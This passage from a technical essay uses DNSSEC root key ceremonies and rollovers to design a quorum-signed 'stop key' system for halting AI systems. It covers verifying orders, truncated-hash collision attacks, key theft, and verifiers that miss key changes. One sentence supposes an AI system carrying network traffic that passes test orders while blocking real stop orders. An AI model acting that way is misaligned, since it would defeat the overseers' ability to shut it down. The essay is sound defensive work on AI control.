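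The quorum did not help because all the signers relied on the same altered software. A larger quorum would only have added valid signatures to the same false transaction.

DNSSEC ceremonies guard against this kind of switch. Verisign's representative reads out the hash of the file Verisign sent, as 32 words, and everyone compares it with the hash on the ceremony computer. To get past this check, an attacker would have to alter both Verisign's record and the display in the room. At ceremony 41, a full round of loading, checking and signing took between four and nine minutes.

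Remote signers could do most of this in two minutes if they had already decided to act. They might spend 20 seconds unlocking their tokens and receiving the order, 30 seconds reading it, and 35 seconds comparing the 32 words as the duty officer read them out. Confirming the site and the action aloud might take 15 seconds, and signing might take 10. The total of 110 seconds assumes that everyone is already on the call and nobody has a question.

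Reading only eight of the words would save about 24 seconds but make the check much weaker. Each word represents eight bits, so eight words give 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. An attacker who could influence the wording of the order would not have to search them all. By generating many harmless orders and many harmful ones, the attacker could expect to find one of each with the same eight words after a few billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes. The signers would then hear the words they expected even if the attacker had replaced the harmless order with the harmful one. There is no known practical way to find such a pair for all 32 words.

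Even a full match shows only that everyone has the same order. If an attacker inserted a false order on the duty officer's computer before anyone calculated the hash, all 32 words would still match. The signers therefore have to see what the order does, on a screen the attacker has not altered.

This is easier for a stop order than for a blockchain transaction, which can contain complicated instructions that are hard to summarize on a small device. A stop order needs only a place, an action, a duration and a serial number. The token could display these from the exact data it was about to sign, and reject any other format. For an order that short, reading the token's screen is a better check than comparing hashes. The spoken words would be more useful for a long order, such as one listing 40 systems, where a signer could easily miss a changed line.

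Even when the screen is accurate and signers understand the order, they may approve it because they believe a false reason for it. Runtime Verification, a company that analyzes blockchain software, attributes the theft of $285 million from Drift Protocol in April 2026 to several weeks of deception aimed at its signers. Someone could similarly try to sabotage a hospital by sending the keyholders convincing fake evidence that its AI system had become dangerous. At least one signer should check the evidence through a route that the duty desk does not control, such as a call to the data center on a known number. The call would probably take longer than two minutes, so the desk could order its one-hour pause while the signer made it.

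## Replacing a root key that many systems already trust

Even if a quorum can sign within two minutes, its signatures are useless if the verifier does not trust the root key behind the signers' certificates. This can happen after a rollover, when one root key replaces another. Creating a new key takes a day or two in one building, but replacing the old one means changing the trust anchor in every verifier. It is not safe to retire the old key until they all have the new one. The verifiers for the DNSSEC root are mostly servers that look up names for internet users, and nobody has a complete list of them.

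### Letting the old key introduce the new one

Many DNSSEC verifiers can adopt a new root key automatically. StJohns's *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (2007), known as RFC 5011, describes the method. IANA adds the new key to the published list of root keys, which it signs with the old KSK as usual. When a verifier receives a validly signed list containing the new key, it starts a 30-day timer. If it receives a validly signed list without the key during that time, it resets the timer. After 30 days, it installs the key as a trust anchor once it receives one more valid list containing the key.

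IANA can then start signing with the new key. Some months later, it marks the old key as revoked in the list of keys and signs the list with both keys. Any verifier that receives the list immediately and permanently stops trusting the old key.

The wait protects against a thief who uses the stolen old key to sign a list containing a key of their own. If verifiers installed new keys at once, they would go on trusting the thief's key even after the owner had revoked the stolen one. The timer gives the owner a month to respond, and any genuine list that arrives in that time resets it. An attacker who controls a verifier's connection can block the genuine lists for the whole month, but StJohns accepts this weakness because such an attacker could already deceive that verifier with the stolen key.

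### When the old key is lost or stolen

RFC 5011 requires the old private key both to introduce a new key and to revoke the old one. If IANA lost every copy of its only root key, it could not sign a list that introduced a new one. Operators would have to install the new trust anchor by hand or through software updates, which is why the emergency plan gives them at least 30 days' notice.

If someone steals the only root key, repair must also be manual. The owner can revoke the key, but that leaves the verifier with no trust anchor. Under RFC 5011, the verifier then behaves as if it had never had one and accepts answers without checking them. The thief could cause the same result, because revoking a key requires only its private half. A stop verifier should not copy RFC 5011's rule for a missing trust anchor, because it would then accept orders from anyone.

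StJohns recommends having verifiers trust two keys, an active one and a standby. Suppose someone steals the active key, A. The owner generates a third key, C, marks A as revoked, and signs the list of keys with both A and the standby, B. B takes over at once, and C becomes the new standby when a 30-day timer runs out. If the thief had used A to introduce their own key, revoking A also stops the timer for that key, provided it hasn't run out.

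If the owner loses A, B can take over just as quickly, but nobody can revoke A. That is harmless if a fire destroyed the last copy, but if the copy is only missing, whoever finds it will have a key that verifiers still trust.

### The first rollover

ICANN planned to replace the first KSK in October 2017. Shortly before then, some verifiers had begun to report which keys they trusted by including short key identifiers in their queries to the root servers. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes these reports as noisy. Some listed keys that IANA had never used for the root. Others seemed to come from a verifier that had the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several machines shared an address.

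The reports also suggested that many operators were not ready, so ICANN postponed the change for a year. It used the time to contact operators and software developers who had not added the new key. According to *New KSK-2024 trust anchor published on IANA website*, by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, installing the key still took a lot of manual work at that time, and very few verifiers could report which keys they trusted.

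IANA switched keys on 11 October 2018 with little disruption. APNIC Labs, the research group of the Asia-Pacific address registry, quotes ICANN as saying it knew of only two internet providers whose outages might have been related. ICANN had not established the cause of either. The postponement may have prevented other failures, or the data may have exaggerated the danger. Waiting was the right choice on the evidence ICANN had, because nobody suspected that the old key was unsafe. If someone had stolen it, delay would have given the thief more time to use it.

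### The second rollover

ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the second change came eight years after the first. The pandemic interrupted the ceremonies, and then the change of HSM supplier forced IANA to start again with a new key, KSK-2024. The dates below are from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

| Step | First rollover | Second rollover |
|---|---|---|
| Generation of the new key | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
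| First signature in use | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Revocation of the old key | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Removal of the old key from the list | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |

IANA published KSK-2024 in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was to start signing. Verifiers that followed RFC 5011 began to trust it on 10 February. By July 2026, the key was present in more than 95% of the verifiers that reported their keys. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) still urged administrators to check for themselves, since an automatic update can fail because the software lacks permission to save the new key.

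A different measurement, in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), was much more worrying. It used online advertisements to make people's browsers look up specially named addresses. A signature-checking server that supports the test answers normally if it trusts a particular key and returns an error if it does not. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users whose servers checked signatures appeared to have one that trusted KSK-2024.

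The test is seriously flawed because a device that receives an error usually asks another server, and if that server doesn't support the test, it answers normally. Adding one more address to the test cut the share that appeared to trust the new key from 17% to 12%, although nothing about the key had changed. APNIC concluded that it could not tell how many users were at risk.

The events of October suggest that the low figure was wrong. APNIC estimates that 35% of internet users depend entirely on servers that check signatures. If 80% of those users had lacked the new key, more than a quarter of all users would have started losing access.

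IANA switched root keys on 11 October 2026, and four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator whose mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left messages stuck. It also warns that servers could keep the old signed list for up to two days, which would delay some failures.

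*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) reports a test of an ASUS router that trusted only the old key, even with the manufacturer's latest software, released on 31 August. On 12 October, Reddit's main page loaded but its images did not, because the router rejected genuine answers for the image servers. The same addresses worked when Niiranen bypassed the signature check. The router used a program whose maintainer relies on software updates, rather than RFC 5011, to deliver new root keys, and ASUS had not included the new key in its update. A separate project making alternative software for ASUS routers had added it in February.

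The test covered only one router, whose owner may have switched signature checking on, so it cannot measure how many people had the problem. But it shows that 21 months' notice is not enough when a manufacturer forgets to act on it.

### A new signature method

The next rollover will be harder because ICANN also intends to change the root key's signing algorithm. The 2024 key uses RSA, like the one before it, so verifiers needed only the new key. Under ICANN's February 2026 proposal, IANA would generate a key in 2027 for ECDSA, an algorithm with much shorter signatures, and retire the RSA key in 2029. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to carry out the proposal unchanged. A verifier without software for ECDSA could not use the new key even if somebody installed it.

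The change to ECDSA is unlikely to be the last, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both ECDSA and RSA. APNIC points out that most DNSSEC keys need to stay safe for a couple of years at most, but that the root key stays in use for longer, which makes the quantum threat more pressing.

Stop-key holders should expect the same problem, especially with verifiers built into chips. While changing signature methods, they could sign each order with both the old and new methods so that old and new verifiers could both check it. Verifiers that accepted either signature would be only as secure as the weaker method, so the holders would need to set an end date for this arrangement.

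### Verifiers that miss the change

If a DNSSEC verifier misses a rollover, its users soon notice that websites do not load. A stop verifier that missed one would reject valid stop orders, but the AI system would keep working normally, so nobody would have a reason to complain. In the two-level design described earlier, certificates from the old root might also keep working for up to three months after the switch, and the fault could stay hidden until the first emergency after they stopped working. By contrast, a system that depended on run permissions would halt when it could no longer verify them, which would be disruptive but obvious.

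A verifier may also miss the old key's revocation. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting verifiers still trusted the first KSK in July 2026, seven years after IANA revoked it. The share was about 0.5% in Verisign's data from March 2025. APNIC suggests that old software packages may still contain the key. If the same proportion of 200 stop verifiers kept a retired key, someone with a stolen copy could still control seven of them.

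The risk of replacing a root key depends on where the verifier is. A chip with one public key built into its circuits, as in Petrie's design, cannot accept a new key. The manufacturer could build in five public keys and add a fuse for each that permanently disables it. If each key were used for three years, the five would last 15 years. But the signers would have to create all five key pairs before production and protect the unused private keys for over a decade, and a break in the signature method could make all five useless at once.

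An AI agent that checks its own stop orders has a different weakness, because people can copy it. Restoring an agent from a backup made before the rollover also restores the old trust anchor. Branscombe (2026) warns in *Key change* that AI-written code with its own DNS configuration may miss a root key change for a similar reason. It would be safer for all the agents at a site to rely on one external verifier, because engineers would then have only one list of trust anchors to maintain.

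An isolated data center may never receive the announcement of a new root key. To learn KSK-2024 automatically, a verifier had to be online for at least 30 days between January 2025 and October 2026. One that was offline for those 21 months would trust only a key that no longer signs anything. The Update Framework avoids this problem by keeping every root file, each signed with the previous file's keys as well as its own, so a computer that has been off for years can check them in order. But anyone who has stolen enough of the old keys can give such a computer a false history. Staff at an isolated site should therefore compare the newest key's fingerprint with one they obtained separately, for example from the engineer who attended the ceremony.

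Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) describes how the internet company restored access to Albania's .al domain after a failed key change made it unreachable. Cloudflare skipped signature checks for the domain, and its servers returned a code warning users' software that they had done so. This was sensible for websites, since most people would rather have an unchecked answer than none. But a stop verifier that skipped the check would let anyone on the network halt or restart the AI system. If the verifier's trust anchor fails, staff on site should be able to stop the system by hand while engineers repair the verifier.

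### Publishing a standby root

The spare root key proposed earlier would save much more time if every verifier already trusted it. If the agency lost the active key, it could use the spare to certify new delegated keys the same day, instead of sending engineers to ten data centers.

The drawback is that verifiers would trust both keys, so a thief would need only one. Suppose each key has an independent 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of theft each year. Adding a standby lowers the chance of losing every root key from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one from 1% to about 2%. The agency can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the standby at another site, with different holders and a larger quorum. A larger quorum takes longer to assemble, but the delay matters little because the agency would almost never use the standby.

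When a root key is stolen, the agency should use the standby key to issue new certificates, then revoke the stolen key as soon as they arrive. Once verifiers revoke a root key, they reject every certificate it signed, including the duty desk's. Revoking first would therefore leave the duty desk unable to order a stop until its new certificate arrived.

IANA aims to publish each future root key about two years before using it, partly so that it can switch early if necessary. But the root will have no standby key for a time after 11 January 2027, when verifiers should trust only KSK-2024. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the generation of KSK-2027 for 30 April 2027. If that key follows the same timetable as KSK-2024, verifiers will start to trust it in February 2028, which would make the gap about 13 months. A stop-key agency could avoid such a gap by waiting to revoke the old key until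 verifiers trusted the next standby, unless it suspected that the old key had been stolen.

### Measuring readiness with test orders

An agency with 40 verifiers could check each one rather than rely on a survey. If 95% of them had the new key, the agency could phone the operators of the two that didn't. Each verifier should sign its reports with its own key so that the agency can tell which verifier sent each report, which was impossible for some of the contradictory reports in 2017. The agency should delay a routine rollover until every verifier is ready. If it suspected that the old key had been stolen, it might have to replace the key before then and send engineers to the last few verifiers.

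A verifier may have the new key but be unable to use it, so a test order is better evidence than a report that the verifier has the key. The order would tell the verifier only to return a signed receipt containing a random number from the order, so that nobody could answer with an old receipt.

A test of whether verifiers have installed a new root key has to depend on that key alone. The DNSSEC root has no simple way to run such a test before the switch, because the old key signs the list that contains the new one, so a verifier that has not installed the new key will still accept its signatures. A stop-key agency could have the new root certify a test key and require verifiers to accept that certificate only if they had installed the new root as a trust anchor. The test key would have no power to stop anything, so the agency could keep it online and send a test every day. It would then find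 out within about a day if a verifier had lost its trust anchor.

An AI system that carried the network traffic could try to let the tests through and block the real orders. The agency could make this harder by encrypting both and making them the same length. A receipt shows only that the verifier accepted the order, not that the machines would stop, so operators would also need to pause real machines from time to time, perhaps during emergency exercises like those in the British amendment. They would start with a machine that no customer was using.

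The agency should also check that verifiers reject the old key. After revoking the key but before destroying it, the keyholders could use it to sign one more harmless test order. Any verifier that returned a receipt would need repair. A schedule like IANA's would leave enough time for this, since IANA plans to revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January 2027 and delete it on 29 April, 108 days later.
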